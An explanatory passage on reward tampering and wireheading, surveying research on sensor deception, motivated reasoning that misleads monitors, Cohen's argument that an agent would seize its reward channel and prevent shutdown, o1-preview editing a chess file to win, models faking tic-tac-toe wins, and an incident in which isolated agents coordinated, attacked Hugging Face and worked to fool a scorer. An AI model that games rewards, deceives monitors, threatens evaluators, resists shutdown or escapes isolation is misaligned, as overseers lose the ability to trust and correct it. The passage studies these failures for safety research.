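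Defining utility over a world model leaves a serious gap. The camera is part of the world, so "the number of pieces the camera shows" is as legitimate a function of the model as "the number of pieces on the floor". Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, and they replied that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both. Either way, the designer has to make sure that the goal refers to the pieces on the floor. A small mistake does limited harm, because if distortion can change the utility by at most ε, two actions with the same effect on the inner state differ in value by at most 2ε.

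An agent that is still learning its goal can also deceive itself about what the goal is, as the paperclip robot could by asking a leading question. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program considers two utility functions possible. Losing is worth −1 under the correct one, to which the program assigns a probability of 2/3, and +1 under the other. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. If the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will conclude from the report that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1.

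Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows only actions for which the program's forecast of its sensor's reports matches the rewards implied by its current beliefs about the goal. Losing should produce −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, so the program can't choose to lose with a sensor fixed to report +1. With an accurate sensor, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral result. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a false maximum reward. The rule usually left the restricted agent only states with accurate sensors.

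The rule doesn't exclude the counterexample. A utility function that values the distorted score is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor is accurate. More reward data can't count against it, so the designer has to leave it out of the possible utility functions or give it a low prior probability.

### "What people labelled a bridge"

Labelled examples have the same weakness. Demski considers a system that learns a model of the physical world purely by prediction, then separately learns from labelled recordings which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. This is better than classifying camera images. If the system finds a new way to fool its camera, there is reason to hope the classifier will reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge.

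But the labelling also took place in the physical world, so Demski's problem with the labels remains. If the labellers got 20 of 1,000 recordings wrong, the concept "bridge" fits 980 of the labels, while "whatever people labelled as a bridge" fits all 1,000. If they made no mistakes, both concepts fit all 1,000. The designer can't add a recording that favours "bridge", because the second concept fits any label that people give.

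Demski suggests using invented cases, which would let people evaluate the system's hypotheses directly. The system might describe an imaginary valley with a sound bridge and no people, and ask whether the bridge counts. It does under the intended concept, but not under the concept that depends on labellers. The system must also treat the person's reply as a judgement about the imaginary valley. If it only adds the reply to its labels, the hypothesis "whatever people answered" fits the labels again.

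### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check. Suppose a model predicts the camera images from a diamond vault so well that it must keep track of the diamond internally. A developer adds a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?" The developer trains the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

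At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates the model's own information about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the training data may not distinguish them. Their answers differ when a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, but in that case the person can't supply the correct label.

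Belief-based reward needs a reporter that translates the robot's internal state into the number of pieces of dirt the robot believes are there. If the reward function instead learns to predict what an observer would conclude from the camera image, covering the camera earns a reward of 0, as it did under observation-based reward. The underlying difficulty is that the unmeasured fact doesn't affect the training objective, which Friedl and colleagues' diagram of a weather-reporting system shows by having no arrow from one to the other.

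### Motivated reasoning in language models

Researchers haven't yet shown a language model editing its beliefs to get reward, but some have studied a possibly related behaviour called motivated reasoning. This means reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants, by emphasising the points in its favour and playing down the rest. A model that did this sincerely would end up with distorted beliefs, but a model could also keep its beliefs unchanged and write a misleading justification.

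In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) produced motivated reasoning through reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to follow a tendency such as complying with harmful requests or choosing an immediate payoff over a larger later one. They then gave it written principles requiring the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and gave more strained arguments that it was following them. In one case, it justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would anger people and so lead to social change against racism.

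A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's. The reasoning also misled a monitor, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B, which correctly spotted some violations when it saw only the final answer but changed its verdict when it also saw the reasoning. The number of such cases rose over training. When Gemini was the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases.

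These results show that the models' choices and statements changed, but not whether their beliefs did, because Howe and Carroll judged the reasoning entirely from the text. They note that a model could sincerely believe its distorted reasoning or could write something unrelated to how it reached its answer. They ran each experiment once. In most settings, the prompt also asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased over training, but less smoothly.

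Even a sincere change of belief in this experiment would differ from the belief tampering in the robot example. The reward function scored the model's answers and had no access to its beliefs, so a distorted belief could earn reward only by changing what the model wrote.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open-weight models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes, which are classifiers that read internal activity, to pick out the motivated responses.

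Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored a motivated case higher than one that wasn't motivated 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model had finished its reasoning, they were better at telling whether the hint had changed the answer than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full text. In one test, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, but its accuracy fell in the middle to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end.

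This is good evidence that the written reasoning leaves out something that influences the answer, but weaker evidence about what the model believes. A probe that recovers the hint shows only that the model represents it, and Mirtaheri and Belkin found that recovery was often accurate even when the model rejected the hinted answer. A model may also have a good reason to switch to the hinted answer, since an expert's opinion is evidence. Its fault would then be failing to mention the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin used existing models and did no reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether reward distorts beliefs. They also didn't test whether the features their probes detect cause the switch.

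A direct test would combine the two experiments. Researchers could train a probe for what a model takes to be true, then track the probe's output while reinforcement learning rewards a false conclusion. If only the model's statements change, the probe should still detect the original belief, and the model should still rely on that belief in other tasks where the truth matters. If the belief has changed, the error should appear in those tasks too. The researchers would also have to show that the probe measures what the model believes, not what a person would expect it to believe.

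## Changing the world while the reward process stays intact

An agent that leaves its beliefs, sensors and reward function intact can still earn reward in ways its designer never wanted, by changing the world its sensors measure. The designer does want the agent to act on this part of the causal chain, for example to clean a floor, so it is hard to say where tampering ends and success at a badly chosen goal begins.

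### From the barometer to the atmosphere

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* explores this boundary with an imaginary system that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. Armstrong uses "wireheading" broadly to mean interference anywhere between the sensors and the stored reward, including interference with the people who set the reward.

| What the system does | Do the barometers still work? | Does the reward still follow atmospheric pressure? | Armstrong's verdict |
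|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Yes | No | Wireheading |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | Yes | No | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire | Yes | No | Wireheading |
| Sets every barometer to record high pressure | No | No | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Yes | No | Wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | A failure of alignment, but not clearly wireheading |

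Only one of these plans breaks a barometer. A barometer inside a dome still correctly measures the pressure of the air around it. Armstrong's definition of wireheading therefore doesn't depend on whether the equipment is faulty. In his definition, the designer uses some narrow channel to measure a goal, which may be unstated. An agent wireheads if it manipulates that channel instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal.

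"Narrow" means much smaller than the thing the designer wants to measure. A barometer and the air in a small dome are tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide plan acts on the atmosphere itself. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, so raising it by 1% would take roughly 50 trillion tonnes of gas. Adding that much carbon dioxide would raise its concentration to about sixteen times today's level. Every barometer would still be accurate, but the result would be disastrous for a designer who wanted pleasant weather.

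If the domes grow until they merge into one around the planet, pumping in air really does raise the pressure of the atmosphere, and Armstrong no longer counts it as wireheading. Some sizes in between are ambiguous. A commenter on the post argued that no reasonably simple goal would make medium-sized domes the best plan, so an agent that optimises its goal would jump from small domes to a planetary one. That may make ambiguous cases rare, but we still need the definition to classify any that occur.

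### What the designer intended

Other definitions specify a causal assumption and count any violation of it as tampering. For example, a definition might count it as tampering when an agent changes a measured value without changing the underlying quantity. Armstrong, who has used such definitions, considers them correct but limited. They work only after someone has decided which quantity the measurement should track, and that depends on what the designer wants.

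Everitt and colleagues build this dependence into their definitions. An agent tampers with its reward function, as in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, when it breaks an "intended-RF condition", meaning a condition under which the designer expected that function to be or become correct. For inputs, the equivalent condition is that the relationship between the task and the reading stays within its intended range of variation.

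They also suggest loosely identifying that relationship by changing a feature of the world that matters for the task and seeing how this affects the later reading. Holding a picture in front of a working camera counts as tampering because the image stays the same even if someone drops more dirt on the floor.

The same test distinguishes the dome plan from the carbon dioxide plan. If a storm lowers the pressure outside, the readings inside the domes stay high, but barometers in the thickened atmosphere register the drop, so the carbon dioxide plan isn't tampering by this test. Everitt and colleagues would call it gaming, because the reward function gives a high reward to a state the designer didn't want, and the agent only has to reach that state.

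However, the answer depends on which feature the designer cares about. Suppose the designer chose pressure only because high pressure usually brings fine weather. That may no longer be true in an atmosphere full of carbon dioxide, in which case the agent has broken the relationship between the reading and the weather. If the test is applied this way, almost every badly chosen goal could count as tampering. Armstrong's requirement of a narrow channel prevents this, because the agent has changed the whole atmosphere, not just its measurement.

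A designer's intentions can also make an apparent case of tampering legitimate. If an engineer wants a pressurised chamber around a barometer, building a dome over it does what the engineer intended. If two AI systems are competing for the highest score and their designers don't care how they get it, Armstrong doesn't count anything they do to the score as wireheading.

Another reader asked why the distinction matters, since a reward function that matched the designer's real goals would fix both problems. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. The designs in earlier sections support this, because they remove the agent's incentive to use particular unwanted paths, such as the one through its future reward function. But the carbon dioxide plan uses the path through the atmosphere, which the agent needs for its task.

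### A boat race, a chess game and a hostage

The best-known real example of a badly chosen goal is a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Clark and Amodei described in 2016. The designers wanted the program to win races, but it learned to get more points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while crashing into other boats. Everitt and Hutter classify this as a misspecified reward function, along with the case of a program for the game RoadRunner that learned to die at the end of the first level because the second was harder.

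Each hit earned the boat program points under the game's rules, and the program didn't alter the score counter or feed it false information. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, since the game offers little else to do and hitting targets is part of the task. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if a program found a similar loop in SimCity, a city-management game. The score there stands for a much wider range of achievements, including population, tax revenue and amenities, so a loop that raised only the score would look more like control of a narrow channel.

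The chess case is harder to place. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, while losing one game, wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that stored the position of the pieces, and the engine resigned.

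The model acted on the environment by editing the file that held the state of the game. It didn't change the rule for deciding who wins, and the engine judged the new position correctly. Whether the model tampered depends on what the user meant by "win". It did its task if the user wanted a victory by any means, but if the user wanted to know how well it could play, the result no longer measured that, because a worse player could have made the same edit.

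According to TIME, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, didn't try at all. The researchers called the figures approximate because developers can change a model without telling its users. They excluded earlier runs in which o1-preview cheated more often, because its rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened its safeguards. They thought the study probably underestimated R1, because heavy demand made its service unstable and limited the time it had to think.

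Critics object to the prompt, which told the models to win, gave them a command line and invited them to look around. A person with those instructions might reasonably conclude that the task wasn't to play ordinary chess, especially against an opponent they couldn't beat. Defenders reply that the prompt was deliberately ambiguous because the study was about how models handle ambiguous goals. Uuk and colleagues rate the study as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking and criticise its prompting, its imprecise definition and the small variety of prompts. Two of their raters found it reasonable on whether it measured reward hacking at all, and one found it insufficient. Running the same games with an explicit instruction to make only legal moves would help show whether the models misunderstood the task or disregarded the user's wishes.

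*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with tic-tac-toe, in which the models' tricks fall at different places on the causal chain:

| What the models did | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Edited the stored board, for example to remove the opponent's pieces or give themselves an extra turn (the most common trick) | The state of the game |
| Replaced the opponent's perfect strategy with a weaker one | Another part of the environment |
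| Edited the code that checks for a win (less common) | The equivalent of the reward function |
| Left the game when the prompt told them not to lose | Nothing |

A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the models had no honest way to win. Both experiments therefore show what models may do when cheating is the only way to succeed, but they provide little evidence about how often models cheat when they could also succeed honestly. Leaving the game is the clearest case of a flawed goal, because a player can avoid losing by not finishing.

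Everitt and Hutter's household robot, which breaks one of its owner's records whenever its reward is below the maximum, gives the opposite result. The owner can see the house and knows what the robot has done, and the reward signal arrives unaltered. But the owner now gives the same rating whether or not the robot has cleaned, so the rating no longer depends on whether the task was done. Under Armstrong's definition, the owner's judgement is the narrow channel, and the threat is wireheading.

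Unlike the manipulation of raters that Williams and Carroll studied, threats don't require the evaluator to believe anything false. If the owner gives in at once, the robot never has to carry out its threat, and a log of the household would contain only excellent ratings. More accurate sensors wouldn't solve the problem, since the owner already knows how dirty the house is.

### Why the motive survives

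Current-utility evaluation stops an agent from gaining by changing its reward function, and belief-based reward stops it from gaining by deceiving its sensors. The program in the boat race does neither. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and the boat can hit 20 targets by completing a normal lap or 90 by circling for the same amount of time. The current reward function gives 200 points for the lap and 900 for circling, so a program with current-utility evaluation chooses to circle. A program with belief-based reward correctly believes that circling will hit 90 targets, so it also chooses to circle.

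The weather system shows that closing one route can make another more attractive. If its reward depends on its beliefs about the whole atmosphere, building small domes won't earn the reward, because the system will correctly believe that the pressure outside hasn't changed. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would still earn it, and would now be one of the best plans left. Before that route was closed, a capable system would probably have chosen the domes, which take far fewer resources and do less damage.

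Whether the robot has reason to threaten its owner depends on what its reward function refers to. If it refers to the owner's ratings, the current function gives full reward for a good rating made under threat, and the robot correctly believes that the owner gave it. If the function refers to the state of the house, the robot gains nothing from a good rating and has no such reason to threaten anyone. The designer would then have to define a well-kept house, which asking the owner was meant to avoid. A direct learner, which treats ratings only as evidence about a fixed goal, would also have no reason to force a rating if it understood that a forced rating carries no information.

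Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs, which can prevent tampering from being an instrumental goal, do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

### When an agent optimises a flawed goal hard

Most recorded cases of reward hacking, like the boat's, did little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when pursuing a flawed goal would do great harm. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants. Both the proxy and the designer's true reward depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

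Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best true reward one can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best true reward one can expect when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. They assume that V̄ is much lower than V₀, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

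Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain to keep the agent at or above this threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Each outcome has some probability of being achieved by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is one in a million, describing one safe outcome isn't enough, and the proxy has to describe something like a million alternatives.

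This minimum depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the total is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they assume that specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes. D would be that large only if an agent with an uninformed goal had almost no chance of a good result. The theorem gives a precise condition for danger, but it doesn't establish that real tasks meet it.

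It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help the agent predict the value of any other, whereas people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups and letting the agent generalise perfectly within each group but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent could still need an enormous amount of information, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. They leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

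In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which really does reduce outages until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The plan requires both exploiting a flawed goal, by loosening the limits, and tampering, by modifying the simulator. The designer could add a rule against either step after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

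In this theory, competence is what makes the agent dangerous. Random commands are unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone black out a country. Marklund and colleagues therefore examine an agent that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from a harmless starting policy

where λ sets how hard it optimises. They prove that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than V₀, as long as the equally good starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But the proof shows only that a suitable combination exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't easily tell when λ has become too large.

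Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, so that the designer can object to bad plans as they appear. Their theorems cover only fixed proxies, so they don't show how much this would help. Updating the proxy could also give the agent a reason to influence whoever provides the updates, as the robot did with its owner.

The theorems describe an agent that maximises its proxy while it acts. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, then fix its parameters and release it. The released system no longer explicitly optimises the training reward, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it did.

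## Which link trained systems aim at

Causal influence diagrams describe an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the plan that scores highest on a stated objective. Most AI systems in use don't work this way. Developers train a neural network to act as the policy, using an algorithm that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The algorithm uses the reward, but developers don't explicitly program the policy to maximise it.

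Everitt and colleagues reason that people can see how tampering would raise reward, so an advanced system designed to maximise reward could see it too. But researchers disagree about whether a trained policy would try to tamper, and about which link in the causal chain it would target.

### One history of rewards, two explanations

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent will come to aim at the signal. Their idealised agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

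In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box measures exactly what the designer should want, so a badly chosen goal can't explain any tampering that follows.

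The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera captures. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will discard the distal model. Its best plan is then to control what the camera captures for as long as possible, which includes stopping people from interfering.

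The sheet of paper placed in front of the camera falsifies the observation, which is link 3 of the six. Cohen points out that there are many proximal models, including one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire behind the camera. An agent that settled on that model would aim at a link closer to the stored reward.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how probable the agent thinks the proximal model is and how long it expects to keep acting. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, and controlling the camera yields 1 under the proximal model and 0 under the distal one. The agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, and the test takes one step, which yields no reward. Without the test, the agent's best choice is honest work at 0.6 per step. After the test, it can choose the better plan, so it expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 per step. Testing yields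 more expected reward overall if the agent has more than 16 steps left. If it gave the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, it would need about 1.5 billion steps.

In the interview, Cohen divides the argument into six assumptions and describes circumstances in which most of them could fail:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
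| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that someone has deliberately designed to plan differently |
| 3. It doesn't start out considering the proximal model far less likely than the distal one | A chess program, which would have to imagine a computer on Earth that pawn moves could somehow influence |
| 4. Testing costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
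| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
| 6. It can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than people |

The last two assumptions make the fault catastrophic. If an agent only covered its camera, people would switch it off and it would soon lose its reward. Cohen argues that a far-sighted agent would foresee this and first make sure that nobody could switch it off. It would then keep using resources to protect the camera, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing its reward raises its expected total reward.

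Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model can still fit everything the agent has observed. If a button marks the false rewards, the model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". But the extra condition makes the model more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether enough conditions would lead an agent to dismiss the model.

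The interviewers also asked whether other AI systems could keep a dangerous agent in check. Cohen answered that guards trained on reward would have the same motive as the agent. A more advanced agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. His answer depends on the guards also satisfying the first four assumptions.

Assumption 3 is especially hard to check in a real system, because nobody can directly measure the plausibility a neural network assigns to each model. Cohen accepts that an agent with a strong enough bias towards the distal model would simply do its task.

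### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also consider both models plausible and still leave the camera alone. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that breaks assumption 2. It ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fixed share β (beta) of its belief. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case among those models:

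choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, ν) over the models ν it has kept

V(π, ν) is the reward the agent expects from policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.60, the distal model 0.38, and everything else 0.02. With β = 0.5, it keeps only the proximal model and takes control of the camera. With β = 0.95, it keeps both models. Controlling the camera is worth 0 in the worst case, while honest work is worth 0.6 under either model, so the agent works honestly. It also doesn't run the paper test, because it considers only the worst case, and testing wastes a step and gains nothing if the distal model is true.

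Pessimism also discourages useful new actions, so the agent has a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. The agent asks the mentor when it estimates that the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or when that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, designers can set β so that the agent almost certainly never causes that event for the first time, even if the designers don't know which event to worry about.

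This guarantee covers only unprecedented events. It probably covers seizing the building to protect the camera, but it may not cover blocking the camera, which someone may well have already done by accident. The proofs also assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general. In the interview, Cohen points to a more practical version, RAMBO. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under a world model that is trained to predict as little reward as possible while still fitting past data. Its developers tested it on fixed sets of recorded data, so it remains unclear whether the approach would restrain a very capable agent.

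### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the picture of a trained policy that wants reward. The essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods. In the simplest such method, the change to the network's weights after an action is

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ gives the direction to change the weights θ to make that action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The reward r only scales the change. A high reward strengthens whatever led to the action, and the policy doesn't have to represent reward at all.

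Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, such as recognising trash and grasping it. It would also strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot were having any, just as it would strengthen thoughts about blue walls if the room happened to be blue and the robot were thinking about them. Turner sees no reason to expect either kind of thought early in training.

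Later, the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history has made it want that. The robot can also predict that if it pressed the button, it would stop caring about trash and put less of it in the can, so it leaves the button alone.

This argument is about reward optimisation, a stricter property than cheating. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model that writes a false solution to pass a test may be aiming to pass the test, not to get the reward used in training.

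Turner argues that training for high reward doesn't have to produce policies that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't organise their lives around it.

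Cohen answers both points. Evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it sooner. Cohen also considers an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games. To succeed, it has to treat some observation, perhaps the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

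Cohen's argument applies most directly to an agent that keeps learning its goal while it acts, and Turner's to a policy whose goals training has already fixed. Turner agrees that the idealised agent AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training approaches AIXI. Turner accepts that an agent could learn to seek out the reward button if it happened to press it early in training, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

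Turner's 2022 essay did not analyse language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He has since withdrawn the argument that systems won't think about reward early enough for training to reinforce those thoughts. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

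### Which physical thing a policy cares about

Leo Gao, another AI safety researcher, agrees that training doesn't automatically produce policies that want reward, but disagrees about what follows for wireheading. For an agent that is part of its environment, "reward" isn't any single thing it could want. The agent can care about the number in a particular register, the output of a particular program, a transistor in the processor, or trash in a can. These are all facts about the physical world, and a policy that aims at any of them could earn high reward.

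Gao therefore separates the training algorithm from the policy. Among all possible policies, the ones with the highest reward tamper. In Gao's account, whether training finds such a policy depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easily a policy can tamper, and which policies the algorithm favours among those that do equally well (its inductive bias). A strong algorithm may find a policy that overwrites the register even if no earlier policy had that goal.

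Defenders of Turner's view object that an algorithm can reinforce only what a policy does. If the policy never touches the register, the algorithm gets no evidence that touching it increases reward. This is true of methods that make small changes to the current policy. But an algorithm that used its own model of the world to search for better policies could find one that touches the register, even if no earlier policy had done so.

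Gao applies the same analysis to people. The brain's reward circuitry acts as the training algorithm, and the rest of the brain is the policy. People can work out that an electrode would stimulate the circuitry, and most don't want one. The circuitry can't foresee the electrode, but it responds once the current is on, much as it does to an addictive drug.

In a discussion with the researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader described how an agent's target might move along the chain as the agent becomes more capable. The reader imagined training an agent to value a button being pressed. A very simple agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, because it looks the same. A smarter one would want someone to press the actual button. An even smarter one would notice the wire behind the button and follow it to its own reward circuit. The reader doubted that designers could stop this progression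 at the right point. On the six-link map, the video is a false observation, the button press is the intended event in the world, and the wire leads to the reward signal.

Byrnes disputed both ends of the sequence. An agent that keeps learning would watch the video, receive no reward and lose interest. It wouldn't short the wire either, because it would judge that plan by its current values, which favour a working button. Understanding the wire wouldn't change those values, but shorting it once would, because the resulting reward would make the agent want to do it again. Byrnes noted that continuous learning is less common in language models, so a deployed model that mistook the video for the button might never correct the error.

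### Experiments that separate reward from the task

A policy that aims at doing the task and a policy that aims at a high grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), recalls a game in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and until the coin was moved, this looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

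In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a language model believes about its grader by training it on synthetic documents that describe the grader's preferences. They then compare the model's behaviour under opposite descriptions. This method resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for identifying agents.

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a capabilities-focused stage of reinforcement learning. In one environment, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased over training. Højmark and colleagues also trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to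 hack its rewards, which raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

The gap of 78 percentage points is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced o3's choice, but it doesn't fully show why, because a model might reasonably take a grader's preferences as a clue to what its developers want. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* helps with this problem by making hints about reward conflict with direct instructions, which show more clearly what someone wants. Over capabilities-focused training, the model increasingly favoured the hints. It also often recognised that it was in an alignment test, reasoned at length, and then chose the misaligned action anyway.

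For an auditing exercise, researchers deliberately trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want it. The model then exploited five reward-model errors that they had kept out of this training, and new ones introduced during testing. It had learned to aim at the reward model's preferences in general, not just the errors it had practised on.

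None of these experiments shows a policy aiming at the stored number. In the promise experiment, the model satisfied the grader by choosing one of two ordinary actions, and the reward process stayed intact. The models' written reasoning doesn't show which link they aim at either. In one example from OpenAI, a model reasoned about maximising its final reward and wanting to pass, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. Those words could refer to the reward function's output, the number stored in the register, or success as a person would judge it.

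Turner proposes a stricter test for a reward optimiser. The system would have to choose reward over task completion in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, do so after ordinary training, and try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 result exceeds 70% in one environment but doesn't meet the other conditions, since the researchers implanted the beliefs and the model had no reward signal to tamper with.

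### The break-in of July 2026

Agents tried to influence how a scorer would judge them in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

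The ExploitGym benchmark asks an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that serves as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the shared message board. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the flag for any of its tasks without breaking in.

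The agents didn't think this would be enough. Their instructions stated that other methods would fail, and they had read the benchmark's paper. They concluded that an AI scorer would read the record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flag. The scorer made no such check, but much of what the agents did next was an attempt to defeat it.

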